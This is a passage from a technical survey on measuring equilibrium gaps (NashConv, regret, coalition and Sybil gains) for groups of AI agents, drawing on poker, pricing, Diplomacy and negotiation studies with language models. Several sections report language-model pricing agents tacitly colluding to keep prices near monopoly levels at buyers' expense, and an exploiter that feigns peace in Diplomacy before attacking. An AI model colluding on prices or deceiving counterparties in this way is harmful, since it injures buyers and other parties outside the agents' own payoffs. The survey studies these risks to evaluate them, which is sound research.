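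Other recent poker projects report how closely an agent's decisions match a reference strategy. *SpinGPT*, a language model trained for three-player tournaments, agreed with a solver's action in 78% of decisions, allowing for small differences in bet size. Its win rates come from two-player matches, and its developers report no best response. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) compares agents for three- to six-player hold'em to a rough rule of playing fewer hands as the table grows. Agreement is a poor guide to exploitability because it weights all decisions equally, however much a mistake loses. An agent could match the reference 99% of the time and lose its whole stack in the other 1%. The reference may also be exploitable.

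The many recent poker contests between language models mostly report winnings, and these can be misleading in several ways:

- Some samples are tiny. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* tests language models in six-player hold'em and also in two-player matches of 100 hands against the program Slumbot. In the two-player matches, *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) lists an average loss of 0.73 big blinds per hand for GPT-5 and an average win of 2.36 for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Luck could easily explain such a difference.
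- The order can depend on what is counted. In 50 seven-player tournaments in *Poker Arena* (2026), GPT-5.4 finished first nine times and Grok 4 eight times, but GPT-5.4 lost 1,060 chips overall while Grok 4 won 3,705.
- One weak player can supply nearly all the profit. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes a side experiment in which six language models shared eight-player tables with a program that always folded and one that always bet everything. All six models made money, but about 99.3% of their gains came from the reckless program.
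- A good average can hide many losing match-ups. In the two-player poker matches of *Game Arena* (2026), Grok 4 won 90% of the time against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

None of these figures measures a deviation gain.

Li and Huang used exact best responses in small poker games to test the kind of search that Pluribus relies on. They measured the largest gain any player could make by deviating, before and after one player revised its blueprint for part of the game. Without a safety check, the revision increased this gain by more than a small tolerance 80% of the time in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in three-player Leduc poker. With a more cautious method borrowed from two-player poker, the figures were 29% and 2%.

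Li and Huang also prove an upper bound on the increase. It is the sum of four amounts:

- what the revising player could already have gained in that part of the game by playing better against the blueprint
- how far the revision falls short of that gain
- what the opponents could gain there beyond what the blueprint gave them
- an allowance for changes in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker if the house takes no fee

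In the first item, the revising player is only correcting its own mistake, but the correction can give an opponent a new reason to deviate. Suppose an opponent enters a pot because the blueprint never punishes entering. Once the revision punishes it, the opponent would gain by staying out.

A program can calculate the bound after each search and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. In the experiments, this rule rejected every harmful revision. It accepted 86% of the cautious method's revisions in Leduc poker but only 41% in Kuhn poker, so it also rejects many harmless ones. The calculation is much faster than the search. With six players, it took 27 seconds, while the search took 170 minutes.

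The bound limits only how much a revision can add to the blueprint's largest deviation gain. The blueprint's own gain is unknown for a program the size of Pluribus.

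## How are these gaps estimated for language-model agents?

To compute NashConv for a small poker game, a program needs the payoffs at every ending, the legal actions and the probability that each player takes each action. For an agent built on a large language model, this information is usually unavailable. If a company uses one to negotiate with suppliers, nobody has written down the value of faster delivery relative to a lower price. The agent's actions include every message it could write. Its strategy exists only as the model's weights, so the practical way to find out what it would do in a situation is to run it in that situation, several times if its answers vary.

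*LLM Active Alignment* (2026) treats a language-model agent as choosing a whole policy, which maps prompts and past messages to a probability distribution over text. Nobody can list all such policies or search them for a best response.

### Turning a menu of policies into a game

The usual workaround is empirical game analysis. Researchers choose a small set of policies, which may differ in their prompts, personas or underlying models. They simulate every combination many times and average the scores. This gives an ordinary payoff table in which each player's only move is to pick a policy. Researchers can then compute NashConv or a CCE gap from the table.

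*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither player would do better by changing its own. If players choose from a finite set of prompts and may randomise over them, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The paper leaves open the harder question of whether one exists when any prompt is allowed.

A gap computed this way accounts only for deviations to policies on the menu. Suppose two agents with a friendly negotiating prompt earn 5 each, and either would earn 4 by switching to a firm prompt. On a menu of these two prompts, the friendly pair has a NashConv of zero. If someone then adds a deceptive prompt that earns 7 against a friendly partner, each agent could gain 2 by switching, so NashConv rises to 4 although the agents haven't changed. Adding a policy to the menu cannot lower the gap of a given profile. Apart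 from sampling error, the gap on a menu is therefore a lower bound on the gap over all policies, just as a trained attacker's gain is a lower bound.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. If the agents are interchangeable, it matters only how many use each policy. Otherwise, it also matters which agent uses which. With four policies on the menu:

| Agents | Combinations if interchangeable | Combinations if every seat is different |
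| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 64 |
| 7 | 120 | 16,384 |
| 100 | 176,851 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Checking a simple profile takes far fewer simulations than filling in the table. If 100 interchangeable agents can each use one of four policies and all use the same one, researchers need to simulate only that profile and the three in which one agent switches.

### Pricing agents based on GPT-5-mini

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) uses empirical game analysis to test whether pricing agents would have an incentive to collude. In the game, two firms with equal costs repeatedly set prices, and a formula determines how much each sells. Each firm's payoff is its profit, so nobody has to judge what an outcome is worth.

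Luo and colleagues created 24 policies, each combining one of two models, one of four histories of earlier play and one of three instructions. GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so they built their table from six of the twelve GPT-5-mini policies. The cost of using the models limited the agents to 50 rounds of play and a choice of four prices.

Luo and colleagues report each policy's regret, which is how much a firm would lose by using that policy while its rival stuck to the equilibrium mixture. The table's last column gives each policy's average profit against all the policies on the menu, scaled so that 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the profit from full collusion.

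| Instruction | Earlier play shown in the prompt | Regret (95% interval) | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | Against tit-for-tat | 0.000 ± 0.008 | 37 |
| None | Against a colluding program | 0.000 ± 0.009 | 26 |
| Earn well even against a best response | Against a colluding program | 0.047 ± 0.009 | 15 |
| Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | Against a similar model | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 15 |
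| None | None | 0.059 ± 0.007 | 11 |
| Earn well even against a best response | Against a similar model | 0.059 ± 0.006 | 11 |

The firms are in equilibrium when both use the policy in the top row or both use the one in the second row. In either case, they earn almost as much as they would under full collusion. The other four policies do worse by several times the margin of error, so noise is unlikely to explain their absence from these equilibria.

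Luo and colleagues limit this conclusion to "the selected strategy set", and their measurements support that limit. Before choosing the six policies, they estimated how each would react to every pair of prices in the previous round by asking the model 16 times per pair. They then calculated an exact best response to those estimated reactions. The policy in the top row fell roughly into the group that colludes with familiar partners but does badly against a best response, so a policy outside the selected set might break that equilibrium.

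This evidence is incomplete because the calculation assumes that the agent reacts only to the previous round. The real agent sees the full history and can adapt, and it sometimes restored cooperation after a long period of competition. Sixteen answers are also a small sample. A price that the model chooses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

### Adding to the menu

In the same study, a menu of conventional pricing algorithms did leave out a successful policy. Luo and colleagues first found that colluding policies formed the equilibria among policies trained with UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried. They then added a Q-learning policy (one that learns the long-run value of each price) with random starting values. It became part of the equilibria, even though most other Q-learning policies had outperformed it on the Q-learning menu. They have not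 yet combined the language-model policies and the conventional algorithms in one table.

A new policy can matter even if nobody uses it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used results from 13 language models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. In their setting, two people each pick a model to act for them, and a regulator picks the rules of the game to make the outcome as fair as possible.

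In one example with four models, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. A fifth model then becomes available. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that give a fairness score of 0.990. Neither player uses the fifth model under the new rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues compared the equilibria before and after more than 50,000 such releases. In 43% to 53% of cases, depending on the setting, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best. This is good evidence that results from one menu often don't hold for a slightly larger one. The exact percentages are less certain because all the comparisons reuse the same payoff tables, which come from about 80,000 games, an average of about 17 for each pair of models under each set of rules.

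One response is to let a program add actions to the menu. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) does this with PSRO, which repeatedly adds best responses to a pool. It treats a conversation as a game whose actions are instructions to the language model, such as "use a calm tone". In a fruit-trading game, the menu began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". A language model then proposed new tones, and the program kept whichever earned the most against the current equilibrium.

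The program added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" in turn. "Submissive" had the highest probability in the original equilibrium, but it lost probability to more forceful tones as the set of tones grew. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure can never cover everything a person could write.

### Measuring regret instead

When agents play a repeated game with a few fixed actions and known payoffs, researchers can measure each agent's regret instead of using a menu of prompts. This works because average regret equals the raw CCE gain of the average play.

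Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and other models of that period this way. Before each round, they showed the model what each action would have earned in earlier rounds, and the model then chose a probability for each action. The tests included 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. The models' regret generally grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms.

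It is hard to prove from a limited number of rounds that average regret will fall to zero. Park and colleagues checked whether average regret fell from one round to the next more than half the time, and fitted a curve to the growth of total regret. In a 500-round test with random payoffs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.6 for a standard algorithm. If those rates continued, ten times as many rounds would reduce GPT-4o's average regret by only about 29%, compared with 60% for the algorithm. Both rates count as no-regret behaviour, but GPT-4o would take far longer to get close to a CCE.

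Park and colleagues also found simple cases where GPT-4 did not seem to be a no-regret learner. In one, an adversary saw the model's probabilities for two actions, then imposed a loss of 10 on the likelier action and none on the other. In 20 repetitions, they could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They declined to say whether language models are no-regret learners in general.

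One response is to train models directly for low regret. Park and colleagues did this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and these handled the cases where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to swap regret. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium rather than a coarse correlated equilibrium. The paper studies a single-layer model, so its results may not apply to large language models.

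*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that special training may be unnecessary. It proves that, under certain conditions, agents who predict their opponents from past play and respond to those predictions eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. It extends the argument to agents who also have to learn their own payoffs. Because the guarantee is about eventual play, it doesn't establish how large the gap is after, say, 50 rounds.

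*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tests short-run behaviour in a market where firms choose how much to produce. It pairs a language model for up to 150 periods with an opponent that always produces the equilibrium quantity, and checks whether the model settles on the best reply. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. As in rock-paper-scissors, a best reply to an equilibrium opponent may still be exploitable.

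The same agents can have high regret and a zero gap on a menu. Regret is calculated with the rival's past moves held fixed, so two colluding firms both have high regret, because each could have undercut the prices the other set. In Luo and colleagues' table, a firm that switches to another policy also changes how its rival behaves for the rest of the game, so a colluding pair can have a NashConv of zero. Low regret is therefore a poor test of whether agents can sustain a profitable agreement, and a zero gap on a menu doesn't mean that their prices are competitive.

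### Cooperative agents that can be exploited

Researchers can also attack the agents with a policy designed to exploit them, rather than build a table. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of Diplomacy to reward peace. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Players score highest as a group if they disarm early, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

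A full payoff table would have required about 250 billion tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), which was far too many to be practical. Most games used more than three million tokens, and the table needed five games for each way of assigning the four policies to seven different countries.

Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that first plays like the peaceful GPT-4 agent. After three years, or once the other players have ten or fewer units left, it switches to a Diplomacy policy trained by reinforcement learning and starts to conquer. Once it has captured more than ten centres, or when two years remain, it returns to the GPT-4 policy, disarms and collects points. They compared the exploiter's points with those from playing peacefully throughout.

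GPT-4 agents achieved the best joint results of the models tested when they played against copies of themselves, but a single exploiter could profit at their expense. The transcripts help explain why, as the agents kept disarming while their neighbours attacked and still attributed peaceful motives to the attackers. This supports the finding that the agents were exploitable, even though Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters and warn that their error bars are too narrow. The models all date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

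Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, but this worked much less well than their later method. Testing the agents only against prompted exploiters would have made them look safer than they were.

### Payoffs scored by another model

The pricing and Diplomacy studies use games with a scoring rule, so the payoffs are known. Ordinary conversations have no such rule, so researchers often ask a language model to score the outcome. Gemp and colleagues did this for three kinds of dialogue and checked the scores for two of them, using invented agreements with known values.

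In the table below, the gain from guidance is how much unguided agents could gain if one of them switched to instructions chosen by CFR. The NashConv column shows NashConv when both agents follow those instructions. Both values are averages over 200 generated games.

| Dialogue | NashConv with guidance | Gain from guidance | Average scoring error, as a share of the payoff range | Scores with the wrong sign |
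| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.010 | 0.037 | 7% | 12% |
| Trading fruit | 0.009 | 0.038 | 6% | 2% |

On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the average scoring error would be about seven times the NashConv. Random errors partly cancel out over many conversations, but systematic ones do not. The errors were larger when the players had reached a valid agreement, at 11% for meetings and 14% for fruit. In one fruit negotiation, the scoring model reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries although the players had not reached an agreement.

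Searching for best responses makes systematic scoring errors worse, because the search tends to select policies that the scorer overrates. If a scorer gives arguments too much credit for a confident tone, a prompt that makes the agent sound confident will look like a profitable deviation. The measured gap may then reflect the scoring error.

*Nash without Numbers* (2026) defines equilibrium through preferences or votes instead of numerical payoffs. One measure it suggests is the share of votes that would have to change for a player's current strategy to tie with the alternative. If 60% of judges prefer the alternative, that share is 10%. Judges may find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score them, but a biased judge can still vote for the wrong one.

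### Noise in the table

Even with accurate scoring, a limited number of simulations makes a gap look larger than it is. Suppose three agents each choose among four equally good policies, so the true NashConv is zero. If each game is scored 0 or 1 with equal probability, a policy's average score over 100 games has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of an agent's four averages will be about 0.05 too high by chance. NashConv adds up this error for three agents, so the estimate will be about 0.15 on average. With 100 policies per agent, it would be about 0.38. Running four times as many games halves the error.

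The *Welfare Diplomacy* figures probably have this bias, because Mukobi and colleagues report the most successful of several sets of exploiters, each based on a single game.

A simple remedy is to use one batch of games to pick the deviation that looks best and a fresh batch to measure what it gains. Using a fresh batch removes the upward bias, but the estimate is on average a lower bound on the true gap, because the deviation picked may not be the best one.

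Researchers can instead underestimate the gap if they choose an equilibrium from a noisy table and then measure its gap on the same table. The measured gap is zero by construction, like the two zeros in the pricing table, even if more simulations would reveal a profitable deviation. Measuring the gap on fresh games solves this problem too.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) addresses how noise in estimated payoffs affects the equilibrium. If a program treats the estimates as exact, their errors increase the exploitability of its solution by a term proportional to the square of the error. The paper's method, NashEval, removes this term and leaves only smaller, higher-order ones. The guarantee is for a smoothed version of exploitability in two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't directly cover the general-sum games in this section.

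### Changing prompts and changing models

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the result. All six policies in the pricing table use the same model, yet their average profits range from 11 to 37 on the collusion scale. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sequence of losses in two forms. Its regret was negative when it saw the full record of past rounds, but much higher than that of the standard algorithms when it saw only the total loss for each action. A measured gap therefore applies to the combination of a model, its prompt and the way it receives information.

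The name of a policy can also be misleading. Gemp and colleagues asked a language model to identify the instruction that had produced a message. With the larger of their two models, it identified the tone correctly 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For "submissive", the figure was only 17%. The gap is still a meaningful comparison between instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether a submissive tone helps.

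A gap can also go out of date when a developer replaces a model. Luo and colleagues wanted to reproduce an earlier finding by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer that language-model agents collude on prices, but the original models were no longer available. With newer models and a similar prompt, the agents usually did not collude unless they had seen earlier play.

After a model update, researchers have to repeat every simulation that includes the old version. If one of four policies uses that model, they have to repeat the simulations for 10 of the 20 policy combinations with three interchangeable agents, and for 171,700 of the 176,851 with 100 agents.

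## What do the measures miss when agents are numerous, copied or able to collude?

A deviation gain compares two profiles that differ in only one player's strategy. This comparison suits many AI agents poorly because they may exchange messages, share an owner or run on the same model, and so may change their strategies together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. NashConv can be zero in all three cases.

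### Coalitions

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone earns 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest earn 0. Otherwise, everyone earns 0. When everyone picks 0, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so NashConv is zero, even though any two players could gain 1 each by switching together.

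In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a profile in which no group of players can switch together and make every member better off. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues use a stricter condition for groups of up to k players. In a k-resilient equilibrium, no such group can switch together and make even one member better off. They include deviations that benefit only some members because a single player may control the whole group, for example by hijacking other machines on a network, or may bribe or threaten the others.

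Abraham and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which no member can gain more than ε. The smallest ε that works is a natural measure:

k-coalition gain = max over coalitions C of up to k players, joint switches by C and members i of C, of [uᵢ(after the switch) − uᵢ(profile)]

For k = 1, this measure is the largest gain a single player can get by deviating. When everyone picks 0 in Halpern's game, the measure is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

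Players can also do harm without gaining anything. A profile is t-immune if no t players can make anyone who keeps to it worse off. Equivalently, everyone has zero vulnerability to changes by up to t others. In another of Halpern's examples, each agent in a group gets 2 if they all stay at the bargaining table. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get nothing. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because leavers always get 1 instead of 2, but a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

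A (k, t)-robust profile combines the two kinds of protection. It covers only one self-interested coalition at a time, according to *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for such equilibria.

Many games have no equilibrium that survives coalitions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but each player would gain 2 if both switched to cooperation, so no profile is 2-resilient.

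Abraham and colleagues show that resilient equilibria exist for secret sharing. Each player holds one piece of a secret, and they need all the pieces to learn it. A coalition might collect the others' pieces and withhold its own. In the paper's protocol, the players exchange new pieces in every round. Each round's pieces encode the real secret with probability α and a blank otherwise, and nobody can tell which before combining them. If anyone withholds a piece, the others stop for good.

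Suppose a coalition member gets a payoff of 4 if only the coalition learns the secret, 1 if everyone does and 0 if nobody does. Withholding pieces yields 4α on average, so members gain nothing by it if α is at most 1/4. When α is 1/4, the protocol takes four rounds on average. It works even against a coalition of all but one of the players, though whoever sets α must know the payoffs.

To compute NashConv, a program needs one best response per player, but to check k-resilience it has to search every coalition:

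| Players | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | 79,375,495 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 | About 8.3 × 10¹² |

Each search also grows with the size of the coalition. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. If all the agents are interchangeable and use the same strategy, only the coalition's size matters, so k searches are enough to cover coalitions of up to k agents. Otherwise, researchers may be able to test only some of the coalitions, and the largest gain they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

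Abraham and colleagues consider a limit on k reasonable because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. That may be less true of AI agents that share an owner or run on the same model.

### Opponents who share a coin

A coalition may also form against one player. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied a team whose members all receive the same payoff and play against an adversary who tries to minimise it. The members can agree on their strategies in advance but must randomise independently. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, they choose the independent strategies that earn the team the most against the adversary's best response.

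The three-player majority vote from an earlier section shows why separate randomising matters. The player in the minority loses 1 and the other two win 1/2 each. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses. Suppose players 2 and 3 pool their winnings, and player 1 knows their strategies but not how their coin flips will land.

If players 2 and 3 each toss their own coin, player 1 loses 1 a quarter of the time, wins 1/2 half the time and otherwise breaks even. Player 1's average payoff is therefore zero, and no other pair of independent strategies can force that average lower. If players 2 and 3 instead both follow one shared coin, player 1 is in the minority half the time and loses 1/2 on average.

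With separate coins, the team sometimes splits its votes, which earns player 1 money. The team could avoid splitting by always voting for the same option, but then player 1 would copy that vote. A shared coin lets the team vote together in a way player 1 can't predict.

A frozen agent's vulnerability to all possible opponents is the same whether or not they can share a coin. As described earlier, opponents who know player 1's fixed probabilities can already win at least 1/2 from it on average without randomising. The coin matters when the target can learn the team's strategy and respond.

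In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) calculated how much a team can lose when its members cannot correlate their actions. With n players including the adversary, m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, a correlated team can earn up to m^(n−2) times as much as one whose members randomise separately. The majority vote, with three players and two actions each, reaches its limit of 2. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the team earns 1/3 when its members flip separate coins and 2/3 when they share one. For five teammates with ten actions each, the limit is 10,000. These are worst cases, and in some games correlation gains the team nothing.

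A team that can communicate enough is both stronger and easier to analyse. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that such a team acts as one player in a two-player zero-sum game. A linear program can then find its best strategy, though the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of teammates. When teammates act separately, finding their best strategies is computationally hard, and even approximating the value of those strategies is hard in general.

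### One operator with several seats

One decision-maker may control several players in a game. A company may run many of the agents in a market, or one person may open many accounts, known in security research as a Sybil attack. To measure what such an operator could gain, researchers would let it change all its agents' strategies at once and compare its total payoff before and after.

This gain can be higher or lower than the sum of the separate seats' gains. In Halpern's game, an operator with two seats gains 2 by switching both, although neither seat gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, NashConv is 4 when both players cooperate, because each could gain 2 by defecting. But an operator with both seats has no reason to change anything, because its total would fall from 6 to 5 if one seat defected.

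The operator may also be able to choose how many seats it has. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) adds this choice to ordinary games. Each player decides how many identities to present and what each one does, and pays a cost to create new ones. Economists who design rules for auctions and similar settings usually assume, in effect, that this cost is infinite. Rules are "false-name proof" if no player has an incentive to present more than one identity.

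For example, suppose ten people split a pot of 100 equally among all claims, so each gets 10 by claiming once. If extra identities cost 5 each, one person does best by claiming under four names. That person gets 4/13 of the pot, about 30.8, and keeps 15.8 after paying for the three extra identities, a gain of 5.8. A payoff table with ten seats can't show this gain, because the deviation adds three seats. Measuring it requires a larger game in which players also choose how many claims to make.

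False-name-proof rules exist for some kinds of reward sharing. But a rule that is otherwise false-name-proof can fail if players can credibly commit their extra identities to a strategy in advance.

### Copies of one model

Suppose two instances of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma with identical instructions and no randomness in their answers. They will either both cooperate or both defect. NashConv is 4 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. But the 4 is the sum of what each instance would gain by defecting alone, which can't happen here. If the model switched from cooperating to defecting, both instances would defect and each would lose 2.

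Decision theorists disagree about what an instance should do. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the action that would be the best news. Cooperating is good news because it means the other instance is cooperating too. If the other instance makes the same choice only with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5 − 4q, so cooperating is still better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

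Causal decision theorists reply that one instance's choice has no effect on the other's. Whatever the other instance does, defecting earns more (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). They would say that the 71% calculation treats evidence about the other instance's choice as influence over that choice. On this view, the deviation gain of 2 correctly describes each instance's incentive, even if no instance ever receives that gain.

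To evaluate deployed agents, it may be enough to know which instances each party can change. A developer who retrains the model changes every instance, so the relevant comparison is between all instances cooperating and all defecting. A customer who replaces one instance with a different model, or an attacker who takes control of one, can make that instance defect alone. NashConv includes the customer's gain but not the effect of the developer's update, so an evaluation may need to calculate both.

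Copying helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint outcome has both players doing the same thing, but hurts when players need to do different things. In the traffic-light game, two copies with no signal have to use the same probability of going. Their best probability is 1/22, which earns each about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.5 when a traffic light signals one to go and the other to wait. Giving the copies different labels, such as "driver 1" and "driver 2", would solve the problem if the model had a rule for using them.

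Copies also make t-immunity harder to rely on. Suppose a system with 100 agents can tolerate five failures, and each agent fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, more than five agents fail at once about 0.05% of the time. If the agents are copies with a fault that affects them all together, all 100 fail 1% of the time. The profile is still 5-immune, but the system is about 19 times as likely to have more failures than it can tolerate.

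### Buyers who are not in the game

All these measures depend only on the players' payoffs. If two sellers raise their prices together, their buyers can lose heavily while NashConv stays at zero.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest collusion. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Pairs of GPT-4 agents consistently reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit and did not mention that lower prices increase sales, the agents' combined profits came close to those of a monopolist owning both firms.

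Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-period Nash equilibrium and 1.92 under a monopoly. Luo and colleagues usually found no collusion with smaller recent models unless the agents had seen earlier play. The result depends on the model and the set-up, but it isn't limited to old models.

The demand formula in this experiment lets us calculate buyers' surplus, which is how much better off buyers are, in money, than if neither product were for sale.

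| Price charged by both firms | Each firm's profit per period | Buyers' surplus per period | Each firm's one-period deviation gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 72 | 0 |
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 33 | 7.4 |

Together, the two firms earn about 23 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, and buyers lose about 39. If the firms competed only once, either could gain 7.4 by cutting its price from the monopoly price to about 1.66, so NashConv would be about 15.

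Now suppose the game continues indefinitely. Each firm charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, and 1.47 forever afterwards. A firm that undercuts gains 7.4 once and then earns about 11.5 less in every later period. Undercutting is unprofitable if the firm values next period's profit at least 39% as much as this period's. The firms' strategies then have a NashConv of zero, although buyers are as badly off as under a monopoly.

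This is an instance of the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, a repeated game can have an equilibrium with almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself.

Fish and colleagues found some evidence that their agents used rewards and punishments. When a rival's price fell by 1, an agent with the profit-focused instructions set its next price about 0.10 lower on average, and the effect faded over several periods. With the other instructions, the drop was only 0.02. When they replaced the agents' written plans with sentences about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the agents' attempts to avoid price wars were probably one cause of the high prices.

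The measured punishments are much milder than in the example above, so undercutting may still have been profitable. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one that priced lower earned more than its rival. This doesn't prove that a high-pricing agent would have gained by switching, because that depends on what it would have earned without switching. The experiment is good evidence of harm to buyers, but weaker evidence that the agents were near an equilibrium of the repeated game.

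*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two pricing algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium with near-monopoly prices even though neither explicitly encodes a threat to punish the other. Banning such threats would therefore not necessarily prevent high prices.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that some researchers use "collusion" only for cases where several firms' behaviour jointly sustains high prices. A firm that prices badly on its own could gain by deviating, so a low NashConv in a market with high prices suggests collusion rather than simple error. But collusion without an agreement may be legal. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) quotes the US Supreme Court's description of tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" and proposes a test to identify algorithms that can produce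 it.

Adding the buyers as players wouldn't raise NashConv. Each buyer already makes the best purchase available at the current prices, so its deviation gain is zero. The loss would appear in the buyers' vulnerability to the sellers' price changes.

The result is different if buyers use agents that choose badly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. A buyer with such an agent could gain by switching to a better one, so NashConv would be above zero if the game included buyers. It would measure what buyers lose through their agents' poor choices, but not what they lose because every seller charges too much.

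### Estimating gaps from samples

With 100 agents and ten actions each, a payoff table has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, so researchers have to sample from it. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* shows that the obvious way of sampling can give very inaccurate results.

Suppose two players in the coordination game each choose an action by tossing a fair coin. This is an equilibrium, and each player earns 0.5 on average. A program estimates each player's deviation gain by sampling the other's action and finding the best reply to it. Every sampled action has a reply that earns 1, so the program reports a gain of 0.5 for each player and a NashConv of 1. The true gains and NashConv are zero, because a player has to choose before seeing the other's coin. More samples won't remove this error if the program picks a new best reply for each one.

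The proposed alternative avoids taking a maximum. For each player, the program samples the others' actions, lists what each of the player's own actions would earn against them, and subtracts the list's average from each entry. In the coordination game, this gives (+0.5, −0.5) if the other player chose a and (−0.5, +0.5) if the other chose b. The program then repeats this with an independent sample, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The result is +0.5 if the samples match and −0.5 if they don't, so it averages to the correct value of zero. Using the same sample twice would always give +0.5.

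With 100 players and ten actions each, one such estimate takes 2,000 payoff calculations, which is easily manageable. The average of many estimates approaches the squared quantity behind the upper bound on deviation gains described earlier. That bound misses equilibria in which some actions are worse than others.

The remedy is to add a small bonus for randomising, with weight τ, so that every action has a nonzero probability at equilibrium. This adds τ times the logarithm of the number of joint actions to the upper bound. For 100 players with ten actions each, that logarithm is about 230. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, τ has to be below about 0.004 for the bound to be informative. Sampling reduces the computation needed to examine large games, but the guarantee weakens as players are added.

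### Playing against the population average

Mean-field games avoid the large table by treating the population as if it were infinite. Each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour, and no single agent can affect that distribution. If everyone uses policy π and this produces the distribution m(π), then

exploitability of π = [max over π′ of u(π′, m(π))] − u(π, m(π))

This takes only one best response, however many agents the real system has.

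A mean-field equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of a large finite game if the agents are interchangeable and randomise independently, and if each agent's payoff depends on others' behaviour only through its distribution and changes smoothly with that distribution. With N agents, the share that takes a given action then typically differs from its expected value by an amount on the order of 1/√N, and one agent's switch changes the share by only 1/N.

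Suppose N drivers choose between roads A and B. Road B always takes half an hour. The time on road A, in hours, equals the share of drivers who use it. In the mean-field equilibrium, each driver chooses by tossing a coin, both roads take half an hour and exploitability is zero.

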